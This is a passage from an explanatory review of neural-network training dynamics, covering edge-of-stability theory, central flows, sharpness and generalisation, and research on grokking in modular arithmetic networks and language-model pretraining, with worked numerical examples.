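| 20 | 1.54 | 21.6 | The oscillation is now large enough to lower the curvature |
| 28 | 3.57 | 19.6 | The curvature is below the threshold, so the oscillation starts to shrink |
| 35 | 1.05 | 17.8 | The oscillation is too small to keep lowering the curvature |
| 40 | 0.32 | 18.1 | The curvature rises again and the cycle restarts |

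In a network, x is the displacement along the sharpest direction and s is the sharpness. Damian and colleagues showed that the third-order term in the gradient is x²/2 times the gradient of the sharpness. Oscillating along the sharpest direction therefore makes gradient descent reduce the sharpness as well as the loss. Their simplified equations are the two updates above with general constants:

change in sharpness per step = η(α − βx²/2)

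Here α measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of the sharpness's gradient. After a change of variables, these become the predator-prey equations from ecology, in which the two populations also rise and fall in cycles.

The two-weight loss can fall only if s rises, but a network can keep reducing its loss in many other directions. Over long periods, training stays close to the path that reduces the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. Damian and colleagues proved this for a limited number of steps. Their predictions also matched the loss and sharpness of two small image classifiers and a two-layer transformer.

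The proof assumes that progressive sharpening occurs and that only one direction is unstable. In practice, the curvature often reaches the threshold in several directions, one after another, and the oscillations interact in ways that are hard to predict step by step.

### Averaging out the oscillation

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) avoided this difficulty in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* by predicting only the average path. They split the weights into a slowly moving average and a fast oscillation around it, and averaged the gradient over the oscillation. The first-order effect cancels because the weights spend equal time on either side. The third-order effect depends on x², so it remains. With one unstable direction, the average path follows

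dw/dt = −η[∇L + (σ²/2)∇S]

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss, ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness and σ² is the average of x². This is gradient flow with an added penalty on sharpness, and they call it a central flow.

The sharpness stays at 2/η in practice, so the penalty must cancel progressive sharpening. This happens only when σ², the size of the oscillation, is 2α/β. In the two-weight example σ² is 2, so the typical size of x is about 1.4, where s neither rises nor falls. When several directions are unstable, the same reasoning gives the size of the oscillation in each. When none is unstable, the penalty is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow.

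The derivation is informal, so the evidence for the central flow comes from experiments. Cohen and colleagues ran gradient descent and its central flow from the same starting weights on six architectures, including a transformer. The image networks learned part of CIFAR-10, and the others learned to sort sequences. The central flow's weights generally stayed close to those of gradient descent throughout training, much closer than the weights of ordinary gradient flow did. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the average size of the oscillations along each unstable direction, although the individual oscillations looked erratic.

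The central flow matches actual training less closely at large learning rates, after very large spikes and in networks with abrupt components such as ReLUs. The match is also usually worse with cross-entropy than with squared loss. Computing a central flow takes so much computation that the experiments covered only small networks.

Where the approximation holds, it explains how the loss can fall over time while often rising from one step to the next. The loss along the central flow never increases, but the oscillation adds a fluctuating amount to it. The approximation also separates two effects of the learning rate. A higher rate moves the weights faster, but it also lowers the limit on sharpness and so changes which solutions the weights can reach.

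### Why sharpness rises

Neither explanation accounts for why sharpness rises at all. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that progressive sharpening "remains theoretically unexplained", though experiments have identified conditions that affect it. The 2021 study found less of it in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. The finding about wide networks fits the theory of lazy training, in which extremely wide networks keep nearly the same curvature throughout training. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports that progressive sharpening increases with depth, dataset size and batch size.

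In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) looked for the source of progressive sharpening. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with ten optimisers that used past gradients in different ways, over learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 1. Once they had adjusted the learning rate for each optimiser's overall scaling of the gradient, the sharpness curves almost coincided until training approached the edge of stability. The shape of the curve depended on the architecture. So in these experiments progressive sharpening came from the network and its task, and the optimiser affected only where the sharpening stopped.

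The sharpness fell at the lowest learning rates, so sharpening may not be universal. But every run had the same number of steps, and the runs with the lowest learning rates may have ended before the sharpness began to rise.

Proofs exist for very simple models. Damian and colleagues cite one by Li and colleagues for a two-layer network. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that, for particular starting weights and learning rates, sharpness rises at every step until it passes 2/η. In that model, the scores of some examples move towards the decision boundary, where the logistic loss curves most. No one has shown that the same mechanism operates in large networks.

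### Adaptive optimisers and small batches

Most large networks train with adaptive optimisers, which give each weight its own step size, and with a sample of the data at each step. Cohen and colleagues extended central flows to one adaptive optimiser, RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. Its stability depends on the curvature after rescaling each weight by its current step size. This effective sharpness also settles at its threshold, partly because oscillation moves the weights towards regions of lower curvature, as in gradient descent. Oscillation also makes the gradients larger, which causes RMSProp to take smaller steps.

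The curvature penalty slows gradient descent at any given point because it blocks some directions that would lower the loss, but it speeds up RMSProp training overall. When Cohen and colleagues removed the penalty from the RMSProp flow, the weights entered sharper regions, the steps became smaller and the loss fell more slowly.

These central flows do not cover momentum or random sampling. Researchers have since proposed other continuous-time models, including one for Adam from May 2026 that *Mirror Descent at the Edge of Stability* (2026) cites. Random sampling is harder to handle because its noise moves the stability threshold. In the 2021 experiments, sharpness under stochastic gradient descent did not always settle, and when it did, the learning rate and batch size did not predict the value it settled at. Sharpness tended to stay lower with small batches.

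### Language models

In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 43 million to 787 million weights using AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. They could not simply compare the sharpness with 2/η, so they tested stability by simulation. At more than 3,000 points in over 100 training runs, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and simulated further training at several learning rates. If the simulation stayed bounded at the real learning rate but diverged at a slightly higher one, the model was at the edge of stability.

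Cai and colleagues first had to remove another source of instability. In some directions the loss curved downwards, so the curvature a was negative. The multiplier 1 − ηa is then greater than 1 for every learning rate, so the quadratic approximation always diverges, although real training remained stable. After the early phase of training, the negative curvature was at most about a tenth as large as the greatest positive curvature, and they added just enough curvature to the simulation to cancel it.

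With this correction, they found the edge of stability in most settings but not all. One small model spent much of its training there with batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences, but less with batches of 256. Models also left the edge when the learning rate dropped. They could return to it after a modest drop, but after a large one they stayed below it for the rest of the run. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, so a finished model may have spent the end of its training away from the edge.

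At a peak learning rate of 0.04, well above the best value, the estimated limit was on average only a tenth of the actual learning rate. Training still did not diverge, but the final loss was worse. The largest model in the study is small by current standards, and Cai and colleagues did not test Muon.

### Do flatter solutions generalise better?

The learning rate limits sharpness, so it could also affect generalisation if flatter solutions generalise better. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that they do. Keskar and colleagues supported this in 2017 with experiments in which larger batches tended to lead to sharper solutions and higher test error. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) connects flatness to generalisation through PAC-Bayes bounds, which are tighter when a wide spread of weights has low loss.

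Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a basic objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves every output unchanged but can make the sharpness arbitrarily large. The same is true of the two-weight network from the first section, whose sharpness at an exact fit is 4(w₁² + w₂²). The weights 1.5 and 1 compute the same function as 0.015 and 100, but the sharpness is 13 for the first pair and about 40,000 for the second. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent could settle at the first pair but not at the second.

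So low sharpness is not necessary for good generalisation. But the objection concerns solutions that someone could construct. Sharpness might still predict test error among the solutions that training reaches. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) cites a large comparison by Jiang and colleagues in 2020, in which measures based on sharpness correlated with generalisation more strongly than any others tested.

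Later studies found that the correlation depends on the setting. *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (2022) questions whether the largest curvature should count as a measure of generalisation. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) used measures that rescaling cannot change, which answers Dinh and colleagues' objection, but still found no reliable correlation with test performance. Sharpness mostly reflected training settings such as the learning rate, and these settings helped in some cases and hurt in others. In several experiments, sharper solutions did better on data unlike the training data. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) report in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* that weight decay and data augmentation often lead to sharper solutions that generalise better, perhaps because a more precise decision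 boundary requires more curvature.

Experiments that change the sharpness directly are more informative than correlations, which cannot show whether flatness itself helps. One method, sharpness-aware minimisation, trains the network to have a low loss even after the worst small change to its weights. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) finds that models pretrained this way forget less when fine-tuned on a new task and lose less performance when their weights are rounded to lower precision. Fine-tuning and rounding both change the weights, so a flat solution would plausibly tolerate them better. These results do not show that flat solutions also make better predictions on new data. Higher learning rates gave similar benefits in the same study, but they change more than the sharpness.

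In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) examined which examples benefit from training at the edge. They trained a network to tell cars from trucks until it reached the edge, then made two copies. One copy continued at the same learning rate. The other continued at half the rate, which doubled the threshold and moved that copy away from the edge. They compared the copies after equal amounts of training, measured as the number of steps times the learning rate.

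The copy at the edge learned unusual pictures and wrongly labelled ones faster, but typical pictures and borderline ones more slowly. Kwag and colleagues had made the unusual pictures by altering real ones, all in the same way. This shared difference lined up the pictures' combined gradient with the sharpest direction, so the copy learned them faster. When the researchers altered each picture in a different random direction instead, most of the advantage disappeared. With cross-entropy, the copy learned only the wrongly labelled pictures faster, because it soon classified the unusual ones confidently and their gradients became tiny. The same limit on sharpness can thus help a network learn rare but real patterns or memorise errors, depending on the data and the loss.

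## Grokking, or generalisation long after memorisation (2022)

Once a network gets every training example right, further training usually changes little, as Soudry and colleagues found with their image classifier. But in 2022, researchers at OpenAI reported small networks that memorised their training examples, did no better than chance on new ones for a long time, and then learned to answer nearly all of them correctly.

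The discovery was an accident, according to MIT Technology Review. Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards wanted to find out how many example sums it took to train a language model to add any two numbers. Their models memorised the examples but failed on new sums. When they left some experiments running for days instead of hours, they found that the models had learned to add. They and their colleagues called this grokking, from a slang word for understanding something deeply.

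### Filling in a table

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained networks to complete tables, such as the table for division modulo 97. In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, and x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. So 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps round to 1. The table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries. The network received each number as a separate symbol with no indication of its size, so it could learn about a number only from the equations that contained it. They trained the network on a randomly chosen part of the table and tested it on the rest.

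The networks were two-layer transformers with about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. In the best-known run, a network trained on half the division table reached close to perfect training accuracy in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely rose before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. By then the network had gone through its training equations roughly 100,000 times.

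The loss on unseen equations rose until about step 100,000 and then fell again, much like double descent during training. But accuracy never dipped, and the second fall came tens of thousands of passes through the training data after the training loss had become very small. Power and colleagues therefore thought grokking might be a separate phenomenon.

The delay depended strongly on how much of the table was used for training. One task was to combine rearrangements of five objects, which gives a table of 120 × 120 entries. When the training set was between 25 and 30 per cent of this table, removing another one per cent of the table raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent, so going from 30 to 25 per cent would make that time five to eight times as long. The time to memorise hardly changed. With much larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose more or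 less together, so the long delay was typical only of training sets barely large enough for the network to generalise at all.

Weight decay helped more than anything else Power and colleagues tried. On the same task, it more than halved the number of examples needed to generalise within 100,000 steps, compared with most of the alternatives. Adding noise to the training process also helped. Grokking does not require weight decay, since some networks generalised without it when they had enough data. Power and colleagues left it out of the million-step run to show how late generalisation could begin.

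Networks trained on the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 memorised the training equations but failed to generalise within the allotted steps, even when given 95 per cent of the table. In other experiments, networks memorised up to 1,000 wrong answers in the training data and still generalised about as well as without them. As with the image classifiers of 2016, a shortage of weights therefore cannot explain why they found the general rule.

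### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. It was a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113. The layer had an attention stage, which combines information from different positions in the input, and 512 ReLU units. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, using all the training pairs at every step, with weight decay that shrank each weight by 0.1 per cent per step. The network soon memorised its training pairs, and it generalised after about 10,000 steps.

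The network learned a method that resembles adding hours on a clock. To find the time three hours after 10 o'clock, you can turn the hour hand by 3 × 30 degrees, which takes it past the 12 to the 1. For addition modulo 113, the network converts each number a to an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is called the frequency. It stores the angle as a cosine and a sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle.

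The network then adds the two angles using the standard identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The attention stage and the ReLU units approximate the multiplications. Finally, the network gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This step needs only fixed weights, since cos(wc) and sin(wc) do not depend on the inputs. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo 113, so the network needs no separate step to wrap the sum round.

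A smaller modulus shows the calculation in full. To add 5 and 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, the network places 5 at the point (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 at (−0.90, −0.43), giving the cosine first. The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), or about −0.22, and the second gives about 0.97. The point (−0.22, 0.97) is where 2 lies on the circle, and 5 + 4 = 9 does wrap round to 2. The scores for all seven answers, with k = 1 and k = 2, are:

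| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Either frequency alone picks out the right answer, but adding the second increases its lead from 0.38 to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at the other. Adding frequencies matters much more with a modulus of 113, where the best wrong answer scores 0.9985 at any single frequency. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied added up the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later proved in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the number of frequencies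 needed for a comfortable lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, even if the frequencies are random.

### Removing frequencies

The first clue was that the network's weights and internal values rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output. But a pattern inside a network may be a by-product that doesn't affect its answers. To test this, Nanda and colleagues split the output scores into waves of different frequencies, deleted some of them and measured the loss again.

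Deleting any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss substantially, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the waves belonging to the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest had been slightly harmful. The hidden units pass on their results through ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Blocking these directions raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. These results are strong evidence that the network relied on these waves and little else.

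In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and found that some take the midpoint of the two numbers' points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The direction of the midpoint is enough to identify the sum, except when the two points lie opposite each other and the midpoint falls at the centre. Using several circles with different frequencies can compensate for this, because points that are opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another. Such a network scored 32.8 per cent using one circle and 91.4 per cent using three. Small changes in a network's width or in the strength of its attention could switch it from one method to the other.

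McCracken and colleagues argue that the two methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the answer is the candidate common to all the groups. So whether two networks have learned "the same thing" depends on how much detail is considered when comparing them. In either case, researchers can say what the trained network computes, which they cannot do for an ordinary image classifier.

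### Gradual change behind the jump

Knowing the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for traces of it earlier in training. They tracked two quantities. The restricted loss uses only the key frequencies of the output, so it falls as the general algorithm takes shape. The excluded loss removes those frequencies and measures performance on the training pairs, so it rises when the network stops relying on memorised answers. Together these quantities divide training into three phases:

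| Phase | Steps | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

A circuit here means a set of weights that together carry out a computation. During circuit formation, the network gradually switches from memorised answers to the rotation method on the training pairs, although its accuracy on them stays perfect throughout. The sum of the squared weights falls during this phase, and falls more sharply during cleanup. The rotation circuit fits the data with smaller weights than memorisation does, so Nanda and colleagues concluded that weight decay probably drives both phases.

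The network thus has a working circuit before its test accuracy jumps. Suppose the circuit gives the right answer a lead of 4 on an unseen pair, but leftover memorising weights add 6 to the score of some wrong answer. The network gets the pair wrong at first, but gets it right once the leftover contribution has shrunk smoothly to 3. All unseen pairs depend on the same circuit, so many of them can become right at about the same time. This threshold explains only part of the change, because the loss on unseen pairs also dropped suddenly, and loss has no such threshold. The restricted loss changed pace at that point too, but it had been falling for thousands of steps.

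This work explains what the network learned and shows that the jump had precursors, but it does not explain why the delay lasted as long as it did. Calculating the restricted loss during training would have required knowing which frequencies the network would end up using. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, researchers usually derive a progress measure from the finished network and then apply it to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the change will happen.

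The delay can vary greatly even when the time to memorise does not. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) trained one-layer transformers on modular arithmetic. All of them memorised the training data within 250 steps, but the step at which test accuracy reached 95 per cent ranged from 6,500 to 21,000. Some researchers had linked the delay to a fall in the effective rank of the weight matrices. In these models, the steepest fall came about 900 steps after test accuracy jumped, and forcing one of the matrices to have low rank from the start delayed grokking, so the fall looks more like a consequence of grokking than a cause.

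The role of weight decay is also unsettled. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained never generalised without weight decay or another regulariser, and they took much longer when weight decay was weaker. In a study of addition modulo 97, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that both too little and too much weight decay prevented generalisation. Yet the original million-step run had no weight decay, though the noise from its random batches may have acted as a regulariser. Researchers have since proposed several competing theories of the delay.

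### Images, text and molecules

Ordinary training on pictures or text does not normally show grokking, but researchers can produce it by using few examples and making the initial weights unusually large. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) did this with a small network trained on only 1,000 MNIST digits. The network quickly fitted the training digits, but its test accuracy improved much later.

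The same approach had a less dramatic effect on other data. With 1,000 film reviews and initial weights six times the standard size, a network learned to classify its training reviews as positive or negative within about 100 steps and began to generalise after about 1,000. With 200 molecules and weights three times the standard size, the error in predicting a property of new molecules dropped sharply around step 10,000. Neither network showed grokking when it started from standard weights. Liu and colleagues also almost eliminated the delay in arithmetic by keeping the weights small throughout training. Grokking therefore isn't confined to arithmetic, but with the reviews and molecules it appeared only because the experimenters had chosen unusually large initial weights.

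Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, reported grokking with standard initial weights, but they measured accuracy on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause mistakes. A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 reached its normal test accuracy early. Its accuracy on adversarial examples began to rise only after about 10,000 steps and had almost caught up by step 200,000. This is a real delay in learning, but it is not visible in ordinary test accuracy. Networks with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the values inside a network during training, did not show the effect.

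The most expensive attempt to find grokking in a large language model failed. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) spent 50,000 dollars fine-tuning GPT-3 on multiplication problems for 420,000 steps, or 60 passes through the data, and saw no late improvement on problems larger than those in training. A 40,000-dollar run that included the working for each problem had the same result. However, the model was already almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had practised, which left little room for grokking in the original sense. The original experiments tested only missing entries in arithmetic tables, not numbers outside the tables. They also trained for much longer, with 100,000 passes in the original run.

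Waiting for grokking may not be worthwhile even where it occurs. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied transformers that had to combine memorised facts, and found that models that had grokked used the same internal steps as those that had not. Grokking let models apply these steps to more facts, but gave only limited help with new facts. When the training data contained enough examples of combined facts, models did equally well if training stopped once their training performance levelled off. In the arithmetic experiments, too, more data shortened or removed the delay.

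### Delayed learning in language-model pretraining

Looking for grokking in pretraining requires a new definition, because so little of the text is repeated that the model has no long period of training on a fixed set of examples it has already memorised. Three studies have reported something similar, and each measured a different delay.

*Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) compared training loss with the ability to copy from earlier in the same text. The loss stabilised after about 5 billion tokens, and the ability to copy developed later. This ability depends mainly on induction heads, parts of the attention stage that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. The study found that these heads formed gradually, from shallower to deeper layers. However, a stable average loss can hide continued progress on a skill that affects only a few tokens, so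 the delay doesn't show that the model had first memorised its data.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten versions of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights, saved during training. They counted a training passage as memorised once the model's loss on it fell and stayed low. To measure generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned each version to follow instructions and tested it on questions about mathematics, code, common sense and science. They did not find a single jump across all the data. But when they matched groups of passages with similar test questions, they found that accuracy rose well after the loss on the passages had levelled off, which they called local grokking.

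Two features of the method weaken the comparison. Li and colleagues grouped the test questions by the stage at which the model began to answer them consistently, which guaranteed a sharp rise within each group. They also point out that the loss on a passage can become low before the model has seen it, so a low loss does not always mean that the passage has been memorised. OLMoE contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each input through only a few of them. Here too, the network kept changing after the loss on a group of passages had levelled off. The routes of different passages continued to become more alike, and this similarity tracked test accuracy much more closely than the training loss did.

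Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that this work used no held-out data to define grokking and that fine-tuning could have affected the results. They trained models with 35 to 130 million weights for 2,000 steps and tested their grammar without fine-tuning. Each test checked whether the model gave a higher probability to a correct sentence, such as "The mushroom went bad", than to an incorrect one, such as "The mushroom gone bad". They then grouped the tests by whether the key phrase, here "The mushroom went" or "The mushroom gone", appeared word for word in the training text.

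In the main experiments, with 60 million weights, the models reached 80 per cent accuracy on the familiar phrases 100 to 900 steps before they reached it on the unfamiliar ones. This lag appeared for five kinds of grammatical rule, but not when the tests were randomly divided into groups of the same sizes. However, the researchers had selected these rules from 67 sets of tests, partly because they showed a clear lag. The models also did not spend a long period at perfect training accuracy, and their training text may have included the same rules in other wording. Phrases that appear in the training text are likely to contain more common words, which alone may have made them easier to judge.

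## Competing explanations of the delay in grokking (2022 to 2026)

A network that groks fits its training examples early, so whatever makes it generalise later must change slowly while training accuracy stays near perfect. Competing explanations include the size of the weights, a contest between two circuits, the network's internal features and rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. Some researchers think grokking has the same cause as double descent. Experiments in 2026 tested whether these explanations can also predict how long the delay lasts.

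### Weights that start too large

Even a linear model with two weights can generalise late. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 exactly fit the training example from the discussion of implicit bias. Here the true weights are 1 and 2, and gradient descent starts from (3, 0) with a learning rate η of 0.1 and a weight decay λ of 0.01. Within ten steps, the training error is about 0.01 and the weights are close to (3.4, 0.8). But for the new input (2, −1), the model outputs about 6 instead of the correct 0.

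Only weight decay can correct this, and it shrinks the distance from the minimum-norm solution by 0.1 per cent per step. The error on the new input therefore takes about 4,100 steps to fall below 0.1. With a tenth of the weight decay, it would take about 41,000.

In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) proves that linear models with squared loss behave this way in general. Some combinations of weights affect predictions on new inputs but not on the training examples. If this hidden part starts at size A and the model generalises once it has shrunk to size B, the delay is about

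log(A/B) / (ηλ)

steps. Momentum changes the result in a way that experimenters can check. If weight decay enters through the loss, a momentum of 0.9 makes the delay ten times shorter, but if the optimiser shrinks the weights directly, momentum makes no such difference. Kim confirmed this in a model where every quantity can be calculated.

Liu and colleagues had proposed a similar explanation for nonlinear networks in 2022. They trained a network many times, holding the overall size of its weights at a different fixed value each time. Training loss was high for small weights and close to zero for all larger ones. Test loss was lowest at a moderate size and rose beyond it. A network whose weights start too large can therefore fit the training data without generalising, until weight decay slowly brings the weights down to a size at which it does generalise. The delay again depends on the logarithm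 of the starting size, divided by λ.

In one experiment, a small network learned to imitate another from 100 examples. When its initial weights were twice the standard size, the time it took to fit the examples did not depend on weight decay, but the time it took to generalise was inversely proportional to weight decay, and without weight decay it never generalised. When its initial weights were half the standard size, it generalised quickly regardless of weight decay.

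Arithmetic networks grok from standard initial weights, which seems to contradict the theory. Liu and colleagues reply that the right weight size depends on how the network represents its inputs. A network that represents numbers well can add them with smaller weights than one that represents them badly, so standard initial weights are too large for the good solution. In their experiments, the weights also grew during memorisation, then shrank below their initial size as the network generalised. A network that generalised late while its weights stayed large or kept growing would be evidence against the theory.

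### Competition between two circuits

Varma and colleagues (2023) argued in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that the general circuit forms slowly but needs smaller weights than memorisation, so weight decay gradually shifts the network from memorisation to the general circuit. Nanda and colleagues had also drawn this idea from their addition network.

Which circuit needs smaller weights should depend on the number of training examples, because each extra example gives the network more to memorise. Suppose memorising adds 2 to the sum of squared weights for each example, while the general circuit adds 1,000 in total, regardless of the number of examples. Weight decay then favours memorisation below 500 examples and the general circuit above 500.

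The theory predicts a surprising effect that Varma and colleagues called ungrokking. If a network has already grokked and training continues on too few examples, it should lose the general rule and go back to memorising. They reported observing this. The result counts against any theory in which grokking is only a one-way decay of excess weight, because the grokked network had already reached small weights. The theory behind the prediction covers which circuit the network will end up using, but includes no formula for how long that takes.

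### From lazy to rich training

A third theory attributes the delay to a late switch from lazy to rich training. The network first fits the examples with features that suit the task badly, and generalises only after those features have adapted. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*. Kumar and colleagues could induce or remove grokking by changing how lazy the training was, in polynomial regression, MNIST and modular addition. Mohamadi and colleagues showed that lazy networks need many more examples to learn modular addition than networks that learn features.

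Lyu and colleagues (2023) proved that such a switch occurs in some networks with large initial weights and slight weight decay, after a time of about (log α)/λ, where α is the scale of the initial weights and λ is the strength of the weight decay. If the learning rate times λ is 0.001, doubling α adds about 690 steps. Liu and colleagues derived the same dependence from the size of the weights, so measuring the delay cannot distinguish the two theories.

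Pracher and colleagues tried to explain what pushes the features to change after the network has fitted its examples. They considered networks with two layers of weights, trained with squared loss. Weight decay pulls the outputs slightly away from their targets, so some error always remains. For any pattern in the targets, let K measure how strongly the network's current features respond to it. The share of the pattern that the network leaves unlearned is then

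2λ / (K + 2λ)

With λ = 0.01, this is 2 per cent for a pattern with K = 1 and 67 per cent for one with K = 0.01. The network may already classify every training example correctly, but most of the remaining error lies in patterns that its features represent poorly. That error strengthens the features for those patterns, while weight decay weakens all features. For a single pattern, the simplified result is

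dK/dt = 2λ [c/(K + 2λ) − K]

where c depends on how prominent the pattern is and how strongly its error acts on the features. When λ is small, halving it roughly halves the speed at which K grows and so doubles the delay. K stops growing where the bracket reaches zero, and this happens at a lower K when λ is larger. Too much weight decay can therefore keep K below the level needed for generalisation.

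The equation treats c as constant and ignores interactions between patterns. But Pracher and colleagues did observe features changing during the delay. In a network that learned addition modulo 97, periodic patterns in the neural tangent kernel strengthened between steps 3,000 and 20,000, and for much of that period training accuracy had already levelled off.

They also point out that models with fixed features can generalise late, as Kim's model does. So feature learning may explain the delay in modular addition without being necessary for delays in general.

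### Rounding errors in the softmax

Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the edge of numerical stability*, attributed the delay to the way computers calculate the usual loss for classification. That loss uses the softmax, which turns the network's scores into probabilities. As with the logistic loss, a network that gets every training example right can keep lowering this loss by scaling up its scores.

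Eventually the remaining error becomes too small for the computer to represent. If the right answer's score leads by 17, the loss calculation involves 1 + e^(−17), which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. The computed loss for that example is then zero, and training on it almost stops. Weight decay helps by keeping the scores small.

Rounding errors in the softmax could explain why networks without weight decay often memorise the training data and never generalise. A network trained with squared loss, which doesn't use the softmax, should therefore not stall in this way. But rounding cannot be the only cause of late generalisation, because Liu and colleagues saw a long delay on MNIST with squared loss.

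### A shared cause with double descent

Test error can peak during training when a fast part of a model fits noise before a slow part has learned anything useful. In *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (2023), Davies and colleagues suggested that grokking is an extreme case of this, in which a network quickly learns patterns that generalise badly and only much later learns ones that generalise well.

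Gning and Dohmatob (2026) analyse a model simple enough to show the connection in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*. Each example has d inputs of pure noise and one useful input, which equals the example's label (+1 or −1) times a small number ε. The model multiplies the useful input by uv and each noise input by its own weight. Let θ = εuv. The useful input's contribution to the output equals the label when θ = 1.

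With 400 examples and 360 noise inputs, the noise inputs can reproduce about 90 per cent of the variation in the training labels. The model learns to use them quickly, so training accuracy is high while test accuracy is close to chance. After that, θ follows

dθ/dt = 2θ [εq(1 − θ) − λ]

where q is the share of the variation that the noise inputs cannot reproduce, here about 0.1. Learning is slow because ε is small and θ starts near zero. As θ grows, the noise weights shrink in proportion to 1 − θ. Test accuracy is about 63 per cent when θ is 0.5 and reaches 95 per cent when θ is 0.83.

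This model groks without weight decay. The weight decay λ has a minus sign in the equation, so it makes the delay longer. If λ is at least εq, the useful coefficient shrinks to zero and the model never generalises. For ε = 0.01, εq is about 0.001, and in the experiments a weight decay of 0.001 prevented grokking.

The delay lengthens as the number of noise inputs approaches the number of examples, where linear regression has its double descent peak. With 395 noise inputs, q falls to about 0.0125, so θ grows eight times more slowly. The near-zero singular values that cause the peak also make the noise weights larger, and θ now has to reach about 0.94 for 95 per cent test accuracy.

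Power and colleagues also saw their longest delays with barely enough data to learn the rule. However, their networks had many more weights than training examples, so that amount of data had nothing to do with the interpolation threshold. The model shows that the two phenomena can share a cause, but not that they do in transformers.

### Testing the delay law

Several of these theories imply that the delay is proportional to 1/(ηλ). In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this with one-layer transformers trained on half the table for addition modulo 97. They used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and trained ten networks at each level of weight decay:

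| Weight decay λ | Networks that generalised | Average step | Delay after memorising | Delay if weights simply decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 12,100 | 9,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 4,200 | 3,900 |
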